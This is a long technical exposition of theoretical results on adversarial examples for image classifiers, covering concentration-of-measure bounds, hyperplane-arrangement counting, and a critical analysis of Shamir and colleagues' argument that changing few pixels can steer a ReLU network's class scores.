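Shafahi and colleagues also proved that a large number of dimensions is not enough to make a task vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits had suggested this for linear classifiers, and the proof covers all classifiers. If each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the Euclidean change that the best possible classifier can withstand grows by a factor of exactly b, and so does the length of the image vector. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images, but a CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which are less tightly concentrated. They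 call the question whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that natural images come from a generator, which could avoid the problem of random points. The generator is a function that turns d normally distributed random numbers into an image. It must be smooth, so that moving its input by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class contains more than half of the images, then with probability at least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)), a generated image is within a distance η of another generated image with a different label. For η = 2L this probability is at least 83%. With d = 100, L = 1 and images scaled to a typical length of about 10, a change of a fifth of an image's length would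 fool any classifier on most images. Shamir and colleagues describe this theorem as a result about data on a hypersphere, but that description fits Gilmer's study better.

The theorem could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two classifiers agree on almost all generated images, then most images have a single small change that alters the answers of both.

However, the limit is much too loose to explain how easily real networks are fooled. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change of 10% of an image's length must be enough to fool any classifier on at least a quarter of images. An ordinary network reached that failure rate with a change of 0.02%, about 500 times smaller, and an adversarially trained one with a change of 0.2%, about 50 times smaller.

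Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, worked directly with the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 instead of using generators. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within a given distance of it. A classifier whose errors all fell in such a region would be quite robust, and far more robust than the best trained models for most of the Euclidean and maximum-change limits they tested. They concluded that concentration of measure cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples.

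### Human vision as a counterexample

A theorem about every classifier also applies to people. People easily recognise a photograph after a few of its pixels change, so at least one robust classifier of natural images appears to exist. If a theorem implies that none can exist, one of its assumptions must be false for natural images. Fawzi and colleagues therefore argue that either small changes can also fool people or no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

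*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) turned this argument into a theorem. If any classifier withstands small Euclidean changes, most of the images in at least one class must lie in an exponentially small part of the space. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) proved a version for Hamming distance. Suppose that a classifier is right on 99% of images whatever an attacker does to 100 of their 784 pixels, and that none of its classes covers more than half of the cube. Then some class must have 99% of its images in a region that fills about six millionths of the cube's volume. Natural images probably meet this requirement easily.

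Two classes could share the same small volume, so a small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. But if the classes occupy regions more than 2k pixel changes apart, a classifier can give each region's label to every input within k changes of it, and no attack on k pixels will succeed. The 2024 paper proves a more general version that allows some overlap. The result shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to learn one from examples.

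The 2023 paper also gives an example on the sphere for which the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing, because the density of one class has no upper limit. In this first class, the points' distances from a fixed point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut between the two classes is robust. An attacker who can move a point by 0.01 changes the label of only a tenth of the first class and, when the dimension is high, almost none of the second.

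Human robustness is less certain than these arguments assume. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small image changes designed to fool ordinary networks had little effect on the categories people reported. Changes within the same size limits, but designed using networks trained to be robust, strongly altered people's answers and could steer them towards chosen categories. Human vision is therefore good evidence that classifiers of natural images can be much more robust than ordinary networks, but not that they can be robust to every small change.

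## Crossing many flat boundaries by changing two coordinates

Because concentration theorems cover boundaries of any shape, they require assumptions about where the images lie. In their 2019 paper, Shamir and colleagues instead make assumptions about the boundaries and none about the images. The first half of their argument deals only with flat boundaries. They predict that if 20 hyperplanes divide a space of more than about 250 dimensions into a million cells, an attacker can typically get from any point in one cell to any other chosen cell by changing two coordinates.

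### Cells named by signs

A hyperplane is the set of points where a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b equals zero. This expression is positive on one side of the hyperplane and negative on the other. With m hyperplanes, every point has m such values, and their signs show which cell the point is in. Mathematicians call such a set of hyperplanes a hyperplane arrangement.

Three lines in a plane usually make seven cells (a triangle and six unbounded regions), so one of the eight possible sign patterns is missing. Every pattern occurs when the space has at least as many dimensions as there are hyperplanes and the hyperplanes have no special alignment. Twenty such hyperplanes make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells.

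The classifier attaches a label to each cell, whereas an ordinary linear classifier compares class scores. Many cells can share a label, so a class's region can have holes or consist of separate pieces. In this half of the paper, m is the number of hyperplanes, which is independent of the number of classes. The second half uses m for the number of classes.

### When a few coordinates are enough

The coefficients form a matrix M with one row per hyperplane and one column per coordinate. Raising a coordinate by 1 adds its column to the m values, and changing several coordinates adds a combination of their columns.

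Theorem 1 of the paper states that if some combination of at most k columns of M has the same signs as the target cell, an attacker can reach that cell from any starting point by changing at most k coordinates. In the proof, d is the vector of changes that produces this combination, so Md has the target's signs. Moving from x to x + c·d changes the values from Mx + b to Mx + b + c·Md. Mx + b stays fixed as c grows, so a large enough c makes c·Md outweigh every starting value, and all m signs match the target. Since d has at most k nonzero entries, at most k coordinates change, however large c is.

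Suppose there are three hyperplanes and the attacker can change two coordinates, whose columns are (1, 3, −1) and (−2, −1, 3). The starting values are (4, −5, 1) and the target signs are (−, +, +). Changing only one coordinate fails. The attacker would have to lower the first coordinate by more than 4 to make the first value negative, but raise it to make the second value positive. Changing only the second coordinate leads to a similar conflict.

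The columns sum to (−1, 2, 2), which has the target's signs. Raising both coordinates by 1 adds this sum to the values.

| Steps | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | (4, −5, 1) |
| 1 | (3, −3, 3) |
| 2 | (2, −1, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 7) |
| 4 | (0, 3, 9) |
| 5 | (−1, 5, 11) |

After five steps all three signs are right, and further steps only take the point deeper into the target cell. The same direction works from every other starting point because it depends only on the target, though the number of steps varies.

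The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. From starting values of (−1, 1, 10), adding the column (1, 3, −1) twice gives (1, 7, 8), which is in the cell (+, +, +). The column's third entry has the wrong sign, but the third value is large enough to stay positive. The condition becomes necessary when the starting cell is on the opposite side of every hyperplane from the target, because every value must then move towards the target's sign. Counting the sign patterns that k columns can produce therefore describes the hardest pairs of cells, whereas in a typical pair about half of the signs already agree.

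### Counting the patterns within reach

For a single coordinate, Shamir and colleagues assume that each coefficient is independently as likely to be positive as negative, which makes all 2ᵐ sign patterns equally likely for a column. They conclude from this in Lemma 1 that changing one coordinate will probably be enough once n exceeds 2ᵐ. The attacker can raise or lower a coordinate, so each column supplies two patterns, its own and the opposite one. With 2ᵐ columns, the chance that at least one supplies a given target pattern is about 86%.

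For 20 hyperplanes, this requires about a million coordinates. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 coordinates, enough to reach about a quarter of the cells by changing one coordinate. An MNIST digit has 784, enough to reach about 0.15% of them.

Two columns can produce far more sign patterns together than separately. Suppose the attacker changes one coordinate by u and another by v. Each choice of u and v is a point in a plane. Each of the m values stays the same along some line through the origin of this plane, rises on one side of the line and falls on the other. If no two of these lines coincide, they cut the plane into 2m sectors. All points in a sector give the same sign pattern, and no two sectors share one. Two columns therefore produce exactly 2m patterns, which is Lemma 2 of the paper. The two columns in the example produce six.

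| Change in the coordinates | Change in the three values | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 | (1, 3, −1) | +, +, − |
| +5, +2 | (1, 13, 1) | +, +, + |
| +1, +1 | (−1, 2, 2) | −, +, + |
| 0, +1 | (−2, −1, 3) | −, −, + |
| −5, −2 | (−1, −13, −1) | −, −, − |
| −1, −1 | (1, −2, −2) | +, −, − |

No choice of u and v produces the other two patterns, (+, −, +) and (−, +, −). The first and third values rise together only if u is positive and between 2v and 3v, and the second value then rises as well.

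An input with n coordinates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns, and each pair reaches 2m patterns, for a total of about n²m, counting repeats. This total equals the number of cells, 2ᵐ, when n is about √(2ᵐ/m). For 20 hyperplanes, that n is about 229, compared with about a million when the attacker can change only one coordinate.

The number of patterns that k columns can reach follows from a similar argument. The possible combinations of k columns form a k-dimensional space, and each row of the matrix contributes one hyperplane through its origin. A new hyperplane cuts in two every region it passes through, and the number of those regions is the count for m − 1 hyperplanes in k − 1 dimensions. If R(m, k) is the number of regions, then R(m, k) = R(m − 1, k) + R(m − 1, k − 1). *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* (2009), a paper on signal reconstruction, uses this relation to prove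 that the largest possible number of patterns is

2·[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, k − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives 2 for one column and 2m for two.

Shamir and colleagues approximate this number as mᵏ⁻¹ and the number of ways to choose k columns as nᵏ. They set nᵏ·mᵏ⁻¹ equal to 2ᵐ and estimate that k changes are enough when n exceeds 2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k). For larger k, this underestimates the coordinates needed, because nᵏ counts the same set of columns once for every order. For 20 hyperplanes and three changes, the approximation gives 14 coordinates, while the exact numbers give 27. The next table uses the exact numbers and shows where the total, counting repeats, first reaches 2ᵐ.

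| Coordinates changed | Patterns from each choice of columns (20 hyperplanes) | Input coordinates needed for 20 hyperplanes | Most hyperplanes for a 784-coordinate input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 524,288 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 230 | 23 |
| 3 | 382 | 27 | 36 |

For an input the size of an MNIST digit, each further change therefore deals with about a dozen more hyperplanes. A hundred hyperplanes would require nine changes.

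### The experiment with 20 hyperplanes

Producing 2ᵐ patterns does not cover every cell, because some patterns repeat and others never occur. With 250 coordinates, the 31,125 pairs of columns produce 1,245,000 patterns, or 1.19 per cell. If these patterns were independent random draws, they would miss a given cell with a probability of about e^(−1.19), or 30%, and so cover about 70% of the cells.

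Shamir and colleagues generated a random matrix of this size and found that its pairs covered about 35%. They attribute the gap to pairs that share a column, since both pairs then reach that column's own sign pattern and its opposite. These exact repeats explain only part of the gap, because they make up just 4 of each pair's 40 patterns, and leaving them out lowers the expected coverage only to about 66%. Near-repeats probably account for much of the rest. Adding a little of any other column to a shared one flips only one or two of its signs, and there are just 20 ways to flip one sign out of 20 and 190 ways to flip two, so many pairs must produce the same patterns. *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* also describes the patterns from one set of columns as "highly structured" and unlike a random sample.

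The paper calls the independence estimate "an excellent approximation", which overstates its accuracy, because the actual coverage is half of what it predicts. The estimate of n is closer. Independent patterns would cover 35% of the cells with about 150 coordinates, but because the actual patterns overlap, they need 250. Shamir and colleagues also report that coverage rises rapidly towards 100% beyond 250 coordinates. Most images have many more than 250 coordinates.

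### What is certain without random coefficients

Theorem 1 holds for any matrix, and Lemma 2 holds for any two columns whose entries are all nonzero and whose row-by-row ratios are all different. The claim that two coordinates are typically enough also assumes that the signs of the coefficients are balanced and independent, and that the patterns from different pairs overlap little. Shamir and colleagues say they could not prove the last assumption, which their general formula for k also relies on. They also let coordinates take any value, however large, whereas pixel values in real images are bounded.

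The counting argument puts a rigorous limit on attackers. Overlap cannot increase the number of patterns, so 200 columns, which form 19,900 pairs, reach at most 796,000 of the 1,048,576 patterns for 20 hyperplanes. At least 24% of the cells therefore cannot be reached from the opposite cell by changing two coordinates, whatever the coefficients are. *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors* (2011), which studies how well the signs of measurements identify a signal, proves a similar but looser limit.

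If m of the columns are linearly independent, an attacker who may change the corresponding m coordinates without limit can reach every cell. This is because combinations of those columns include every possible list of m values, and hence every sign pattern. Randomness is needed only for the claim that far fewer than m changes are enough.

Shamir and colleagues give a worst case in which an attacker has to change every coordinate. In the starting cell all coordinates are below 1, and in the target cell all are above 2. They point out that this takes 2n hyperplanes, two for each coordinate, which would be 1,568 for an MNIST digit. But n hyperplanes are enough, one per coordinate at xⱼ = 1.5, because moving from the cell where all coordinates are below 1.5 to the cell where all are above it still requires changing all n coordinates.

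The difficulty of this case depends on which coordinates each hyperplane uses, as well as on the number of hyperplanes. If 20 hyperplanes each depend on a different single coordinate, moving between opposite cells requires changing 20 coordinates, even if the input has a million. Each column of the matrix then has at most one nonzero entry, so changing one coordinate affects at most one of the 20 values. Random matrices almost never have this structure, but trained ones might.

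### Are trained weights like random ones?

In a ReLU network, each first-layer unit switches on or off at a hyperplane in the input space whose coefficients are the unit's weights. The weights that connect one input coordinate to all the first-layer units form a column of M. Training starts from random weights with balanced signs, so the question is how much of this randomness remains after training.

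A good deal of the randomness in a network's initial weights survives training. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) studied the signs of the weights in two trained image networks and a language model. Small blocks of neighbouring signs were almost as unpredictable as coin flips. In a small language model that they trained from scratch, well under half of the signs had changed by the end, whereas a complete reshuffling would have changed about half. However, they tested for randomness in the largest internal matrices, which may not include the layer that takes the pixels as input.

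Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, did test that layer. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and computed each weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. In the first layer, as in later ones, the spacing between neighbouring singular values was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random matrix. In the second hidden layer, which they examined more closely, only the few directions with the largest singular values departed clearly from randomness. They describe the trained weights as a random bulk left over from the start of training plus a small number of learned directions, but warn that weights can look random in such tests and still contain learned information.

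The randomness survives partly because training cannot adjust weights that have no effect on the network's output for the training images. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that if all training data lie in a flat subspace, the part of each first-layer weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image and black is coded as zero, training never updates the weights attached to that pixel, so the pixel's column of M stays as random as it was at the start.

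The learned part is far from random. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) found that weights for neighbouring pixels in convolutional filters were strongly correlated, with some sign of the same effect in the input layer of a fully connected network. It also found more very large and very small weights than a normal distribution would produce. Lemmas 1 and 2 need no particular distribution of weight sizes, but the correlations matter because they give neighbouring pixels similar columns, which reach many of the same patterns. An attacker would do better to choose pixels that are far apart.

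These correlations can be consistent with the coin-flip signs that Sakai and Ichikawa found, because large weights contribute most to a correlation, while each sign counts equally regardless of the weight's size. Training may therefore shape the large weights and leave many small ones with their original signs.

The learned structure is visible in convolutional networks, where first-layer filters often learn to detect edges and blobs, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) found smooth and redundant filters in every layer of a network trained on ImageNet. Even in fully connected networks, units can learn to respond mainly to one small part of the input, as *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) showed on synthetic tasks. Most of the coefficients in such a unit's hyperplane are close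 to zero.

Coefficients of exactly zero are a greater problem for the two-coordinate estimate, and every convolutional network has them by design. If a first layer applies 3-by-3 filters at all 784 positions of an MNIST digit, each pixel affects units at no more than nine positions. Flipping every unit's state would then require changing at least 88 pixels, even if the filters were random. This resembles the worst case, in which each hyperplane depends on its own coordinate.

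In practice, there are also many more hyperplanes than in the experiment. One network that Thamm and colleagues trained has 3,072 input coordinates and 512 units in its first layer. By the exact count, an attacker would have to be able to change at least 42 coordinates to produce any chosen on/off pattern in that layer, whatever the weights. That is far more than two, though still only 1.4% of the input.

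An attacker rarely needs to reach a particular cell, though, because any cell with the chosen label will do. If a thousand labels were scattered at random over the million cells made by 20 hyperplanes, changing one coordinate of a 784-coordinate input could reach about 79% of the labels. In real networks, neighbouring cells usually share a label, so the labels are not scattered at random. For deep networks, Shamir and colleagues therefore aim to control the class scores rather than reach a chosen cell.

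## Steering a deep network by changing one coordinate more than it has classes

Shamir and colleagues treat a deep network as a piecewise linear map from n input coordinates to m class scores, with m much smaller than n. They argue that by changing about m coordinates, an attacker can give an image exactly the same scores as any other image. If the other image is a cat, the network labels the altered image "cat" too, with the same confidence.

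The argument applies to networks of any depth, including those with convolutional and max-pooling layers, and to any rule for turning scores into a label. As before, coordinates may take any real value.

### Following a path through score space

Let x be the image to alter and y any image with the target label. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point (1 − α)x + αy moves in a straight line from x to y, and the network's outputs trace a path through the m-dimensional space of scores, from the scores of x to those of y. Scores change linearly within a cell, so the path is made of straight segments, with bends where a unit switches on or off.

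The points on the line usually differ from x in every coordinate, so they are no use as adversarial examples. The attacker instead fixes all but m coordinates at their values in x and tries to make the scores follow the same path by changing the m free coordinates.

The local matrix for the free coordinates is m by m. If it is invertible, exactly one direction of movement in the free coordinates takes the scores along the path. The attacker moves in that direction until a unit switches or the path bends, then computes the new direction and continues until the scores equal those of y.

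For example, suppose that a network has three inputs and two scores,

A = relu(x₁) + relu(x₃) and B = relu(x₂) + 2·relu(x₁ − 2),

where relu(z) stands for max(0, z). The input x = (1, 1, 1) has the scores A = 2 and B = 1, so its label is A. The input y = (0.5, 5, 3.5) has the scores A = 4 and B = 5, so its label is B. No unit switches on the line between them, and the path in score space is straight, with B rising twice as fast as A. The attacker freezes x₃ at 1.

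At first, A rises at the same rate as x₁, and B at the same rate as x₂, so x₂ has to rise twice as fast as x₁. When x₁ reaches 2, the last unit switches on, and the local matrix changes from (1, 0; 0, 1) to (1, 0; 2, 1). Raising x₁ alone now raises both scores in the right proportion, so x₂ stays constant.

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
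| Last unit switches on | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| End | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Image with the target label (y) | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |

The end point has the same scores as y but differs from x in only two coordinates. On the way there, the attacker crossed a boundary at x₁ = 2 that the line from x to y does not cross.

### Why the argument needs Hamming distance

The route may take an enormous number of steps, since a network with t units can have up to 2ᵗ on/off patterns. The number of steps doesn't affect the Hamming distance, because every step changes the same m coordinates. If an attacker moves two coordinates by 0.1 each, a thousand times in the same direction, the Hamming distance stays at 2 while the Euclidean distance grows from 0.14 to 141. Shamir and colleagues note that their argument fails for this reason with any other distance.

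The network has no memory, so the attacker can compute the whole route privately and submit only the final image. But the procedure is a way to explain adversarial examples rather than a practical attack, because it is slower than gradient methods and requires full knowledge of the network and infinitely precise numbers.

### How the route can get stuck

Shamir and colleagues distinguish "hard" failures, in which the route stops after a finite number of steps, from "soft" ones, in which it continues forever without arriving.

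Steering fails outright if the local matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, because the free coordinates then can't move the scores in some directions. Shamir and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely, because a random matrix of real numbers is singular with probability zero. A network has only finitely many on/off patterns and finitely many sets of m coordinates, so they conclude that the probability of meeting any singular matrix is also zero.

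The other hard failure is reflection. Suppose a network's only score is |x₁|, which two units can compute as relu(x₁) + relu(−x₁), and the attacker wants to lower it from 3 to −1. Lowering x₁ from 3 works until x₁ reaches 0. Past that point the score rises again, so the attacker has to turn back as soon as they cross the boundary.

Reflection occurs at a boundary exactly when the local matrices on its two sides have determinants of opposite sign. A matrix's determinant is the factor by which it scales volumes, with a minus sign if it also turns shapes into their mirror images.

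Electrical engineers have modelled circuits with piecewise linear functions since the 1950s, and the theory of these functions includes a condition that rules out reflection. If the determinants of all the local matrices have the same nonzero sign, the function reaches every possible output, as Griewank, Bernt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Solving piecewise linear equations in abs-normal form*. *On Piecewise Linear Functions and Piecewise Linear Equations* shows that almost all outputs then have the same number of solutions.

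As predicted, m coordinates are therefore enough whenever they pass this test. The test requires the determinant to have the same sign in every cell, and nobody seems to have shown this for any set of pixels in a trained network. A set that fails the test can still work. Griewank and colleagues describe functions from the plane to itself that reach every output even though their determinants change sign, so a target may be reachable by another route when reflection blocks the first.

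Shamir and colleagues avoid reflection by letting the attacker change one more coordinate, for a total of m + 1. Each required change in the scores then corresponds to a line of possible input changes. This line generally crosses the boundary that caused the reflection, so the attacker can move toward a randomly chosen point on the part of the line beyond it.

Suppose the score in the example also depends on a second coordinate and is now |x₁| + x₂. At (0, 0) the score is 0. On the far side, where x₁ is negative, the score is −1 wherever x₂ = x₁ − 1, for instance at (−1, −2). The score falls steadily from (0, 0) to that point, so the attacker can cross the boundary without turning back.

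### Endless routes

A soft failure could be a route that continues forever without converging. Shamir and colleagues rule this out for m free coordinates. The network has finitely many local matrices, so if all are invertible, the distance the input must move per unit of progress along the score path is bounded. The score path has finite length, so the route does too.

The paper bases the limit on the matrices' eigenvalues, but it should use their singular values. The only eigenvalue of the matrix (1, 1000; 0, 1) is 1, yet the matrix shrinks the vector (−1000, 1) to (0, 1). The conclusion still holds, because a finite set of invertible matrices also has a smallest singular value.

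The remaining possibility is a "sinkhole", in which infinitely many ever-shorter steps converge on a point before the scores reach their target. This can happen if the score is |x₁| + |x₂| and the attacker starts from (3, 0) and tries to lower it to −1. Every step in the table lowers the score and crosses into the next quadrant.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
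| 2 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |

Each step is half as long as the one before, so the spiral's total length is about 6.7, and it never gets past (0, 0). Shamir and colleagues suggest that choosing directions at random might get around such points. They leave open whether soft failures can be ruled out.

When there are exactly m free coordinates and the matrices are invertible, a short argument rules out sinkholes. Suppose infinitely many steps converge on a point p. Close to p, the rest of the score path is a straight segment that ends at the scores of p. In any cell that touches p, the invertible matrix maps exactly one straight segment of inputs onto this segment, and that input segment ends at p. Cells are convex, so the attacker reaches p in one step without leaving the cell, which contradicts the assumption of infinitely many steps.

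This argument doesn't apply to the spiral, which has two free coordinates and one score, so many different moves lower the score equally. The extra coordinate that lets the attacker get past a reflection therefore also makes sinkholes possible.

### Eleven pixels of a handwritten seven

Shamir and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs and 95.72% test accuracy. MNIST has ten classes, so changing 11 pixels should be enough. They chose the 11 pixels whose brightness varies most across the training images and started from an image of a "7".

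They ran the randomised method 1,000 times and kept the best result. A run ended if it strayed from the score path, which rounding errors can cause, or if it exceeded 2,000 steps. Many runs failed, but the successful ones turned the "7" into every other digit by changing the same 11 pixels in different ways.

When the target was a "3", the score for "3" rose from 2.37 to 18.69 and the score for "7" fell from 11.98 to 4.52. All ten scores matched those of the target image to two decimal places. Softmax converts these scores into a probability of over 99.99% for "3". With 10 pixels, the method found no adversarial examples.

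The result shows that the method can work, but it is a small test of a general claim. The argument is supposed to hold for networks of any depth and for an arbitrary set of pixels, but the experiment used a network with one hidden layer and one set of pixels, chosen because they vary a lot. Shamir and colleagues show results for one starting image and do not report what share of the runs succeeded or how many sets of 10 pixels they tried. They also simplified the method by choosing random points on the whole line of possible input changes, rather than only on the part beyond the boundary.

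### When too few units are on

Each local matrix is a product of weight matrices in which the units that are off contribute nothing. If only r units in some layer are on, later layers depend on the input only through r numbers. The local matrix then has rank at most r, so the scores can move in at most r independent directions. If r is less than m, the matrix is singular whatever the weights are. We therefore can't rely on the claim that singular matrices have probability zero, which would be correct if the entries of each local matrix were independent random numbers.

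The small network in the first section, with two inputs, two units and two scores, has this problem in three of its four cells. When only one unit is on, both scores depend on the input only through that unit, so both rows of the matrix are multiples of its input weights. When neither unit is on, the matrix is all zeros. Small changes to the weights do not help, because a unit whose input is clearly negative stays off. An extra free coordinate adds a column to the matrix but cannot raise the rank above r.

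How much this matters depends on the width of the layers. If each of 256 units were independently on with probability one half, the probability that fewer than ten were on would be about 10⁻⁶¹. Trained units do not behave this way, but the MNIST network still had many more active units than needed.

Other networks have too few units even when all of them are on. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes a thousand ImageNet scores from a final layer of 512 numbers, so the local matrix for any thousand coordinates is singular at every input. Because the scores can vary in only 512 dimensions, the predicted number of coordinates an attacker must change should be about 512 instead of a thousand.

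### Sets of coordinates that cannot work

Shamir and colleagues tell the attacker to choose an "arbitrary subset" of the coordinates. A network with four inputs and one score shows that this goes too far:

f = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) − relu(x₃) − relu(x₄).

The label is "positive" or "negative" according to the sign of f. The attacker has one score to control, so m is 1 and two free coordinates should be enough. The attacker starts at (3, 0, 0, 0), where f = 3, and wants to match the score at (0, 0, 5, 0), where f = −5.

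If x₁ and x₃ are free, the attacker can easily do this by copying both values from the target. It is impossible when x₁ and x₂ are the free coordinates, because the last two terms stay at zero and the first two cannot be negative, so f never falls below zero. The route stops at f = 0, where all the units are off and the local matrix is zero.

This example depends on a coincidence, because the lowest score the attacker can reach is exactly the score at which the label changes. Small changes to the weights can let the attacker push the score past that point. If the third unit also had a weight of −0.01 on x₁, setting x₁ to −1,000 would give f = −10.

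A network with three inputs and six units has no such weakness:

f = 1 + |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₃|,

where each absolute value takes two units. The attacker starts at (3, 0, 0), where f = 4, and the target is (0, 0, 5), where f = −4. If x₁ and x₂ are free, f cannot fall below 1. Even if every weight and constant in the network shifts by up to 0.05, f stays above 0.8 whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. If x₁ and x₃ are free, the attacker can again copy the target.

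The entries of the local matrices for x₁ and x₂ are all 1 or −1, so the score can always move and none of these matrices is singular in the relevant sense. The failure is a sinkhole, with the same spiral around (0, 0) as before. Random choices cannot help because no values of x₁ and x₂ give a negative score.

Adding more free coordinates may not help either. With the score 1 + |x₁| + … + |x₇₈₃| − |x₇₈₄|, an attacker could change the first 783 coordinates without changing the label, although changing the last one alone would change it.

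The gap in the argument comes from freezing coordinates. Shamir and colleagues point out that some combinations of scores may be impossible for any input, and that the score path avoids them because every point on it comes from a real input. But those inputs were free to vary in all n coordinates. Freezing most coordinates shrinks the range of possible scores, and the path may leave that range. In the last three-input example, the path runs from 4 to −4, but scores below 1 become unreachable when x₃ is frozen.

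Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved a general result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and as many outputs as inputs. Freezing all but m coordinates leaves a network of this form. If all the weights from the hidden units to some score are positive, that score cannot fall below its constant term, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Such weights fill a region of positive volume in the space of all weights, so they have positive probability, but they are very rare in wide networks. If the signs of 256 weights were coin tosses, all of them would be positive with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷.

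Jiang and Haghtalab also describe a design that can produce every output whatever its weights are. Many transformers use blocks that normalise their input, apply a function to it and add the result to the original input. Normalisation limits the size of this result, but the original input can be any size, so every target output has some input that produces it. An ordinary ReLU classifier has no direct connection like this from its pixels to its scores.

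The counterexamples therefore show that the claim does not hold for every set of coordinates in every network. They do not rule out a weaker claim, that almost any set of m + 1 pixels works in a wide network whose weights are mostly disordered. This weaker claim is plausible, but the MNIST experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Telling good sets from bad ones

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer and one score reaches every value if and only if it can produce both a positive and a negative value after all its constants are set to zero. This gives an exact test of whether a set of free coordinates can reach every score. In the six-unit network, freeing x₁ and x₃ is enough because it leaves |x₁| − |x₃|, which takes both signs, while freeing x₁ and x₂ is not, because it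 leaves |x₁| + |x₂|, which is never negative.

Frozen coordinates only add constants to the inputs of the hidden units, so whether a set of pixels passes the test depends on the network's weights and not on the image. In this type of network, a set that can produce every score from one image can do so from any image, though the changes needed may differ greatly in size.

The same paper gives a geometric version of the test that explains why the six-unit example is stable and the four-unit one is not. Each unit's weights on the free coordinates form an arrow from the origin, scaled by the size of the unit's output weight. For the units that raise the score, the possible sums of these arrows, each multiplied by its own fraction from 0 to 1, fill a shape called a zonotope. The units that lower the score form a second zonotope in the same way. With the constants set to zero, the score can become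 negative exactly when the second zonotope extends outside the first.

In the four-unit network with x₁ and x₂ free, the raising units have arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which fill a square with one corner at the origin. The lowering units ignore x₁ and x₂, so their shape is a single point at that corner. A tiny weight in the wrong direction, such as the −0.01 above, pushes it outside the square. In the six-unit network, the raising units have arrows in all four directions, which fill a square centred on the origin. The lowering units' point is at the centre, so small weights leave it well inside.

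Froese and colleagues showed that deciding whether a network passes this test is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that restricting the number of free coordinates helps only a little. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no general method is much faster than going through all the cells. With 11 free pixels, a layer of 256 units can have about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ cells. Particular networks may be much easier to test, and an attacker can always try a set of pixels and see whether it works.

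Published responses have mostly accepted the 2019 argument. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, say its proof holds "under rather mild conditions". They compare the path-following method with the simplex algorithm, which solves optimisation problems by moving from corner to corner of a polyhedron. Their main objection is that nothing limits how far each coordinate may have to move, and they use Euclidean distance instead.

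*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) continues in that direction. Neither paper proves or corrects the claim about m + 1 coordinates. There seems to be no later proof of that claim and no published criticism of the step about singular matrices.

### A sufficient number, not a minimum

To change the label, an attacker only has to make the target class's score the largest, which requires much less than copying all m scores of another image. Even copying all the softmax probabilities requires matching only m − 1 differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the label. The method that failed with 10 pixels on MNIST was trying to match all ten scores exactly, so its failure is not evidence that changing a label takes 11 pixels.

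If coordinates may take any value, changing a single one can be enough to produce a chosen label. Suppose a linear classifier has ten classes and random weights. Raising one pixel far enough makes the classifier choose the class with the largest weight on that pixel, and lowering it far enough makes it choose the class with the smallest. A given target class has a one in ten chance of having the largest weight and the same chance of having the smallest, so about a fifth of the pixels, or 157 out of 784, can produce the target label on their own.

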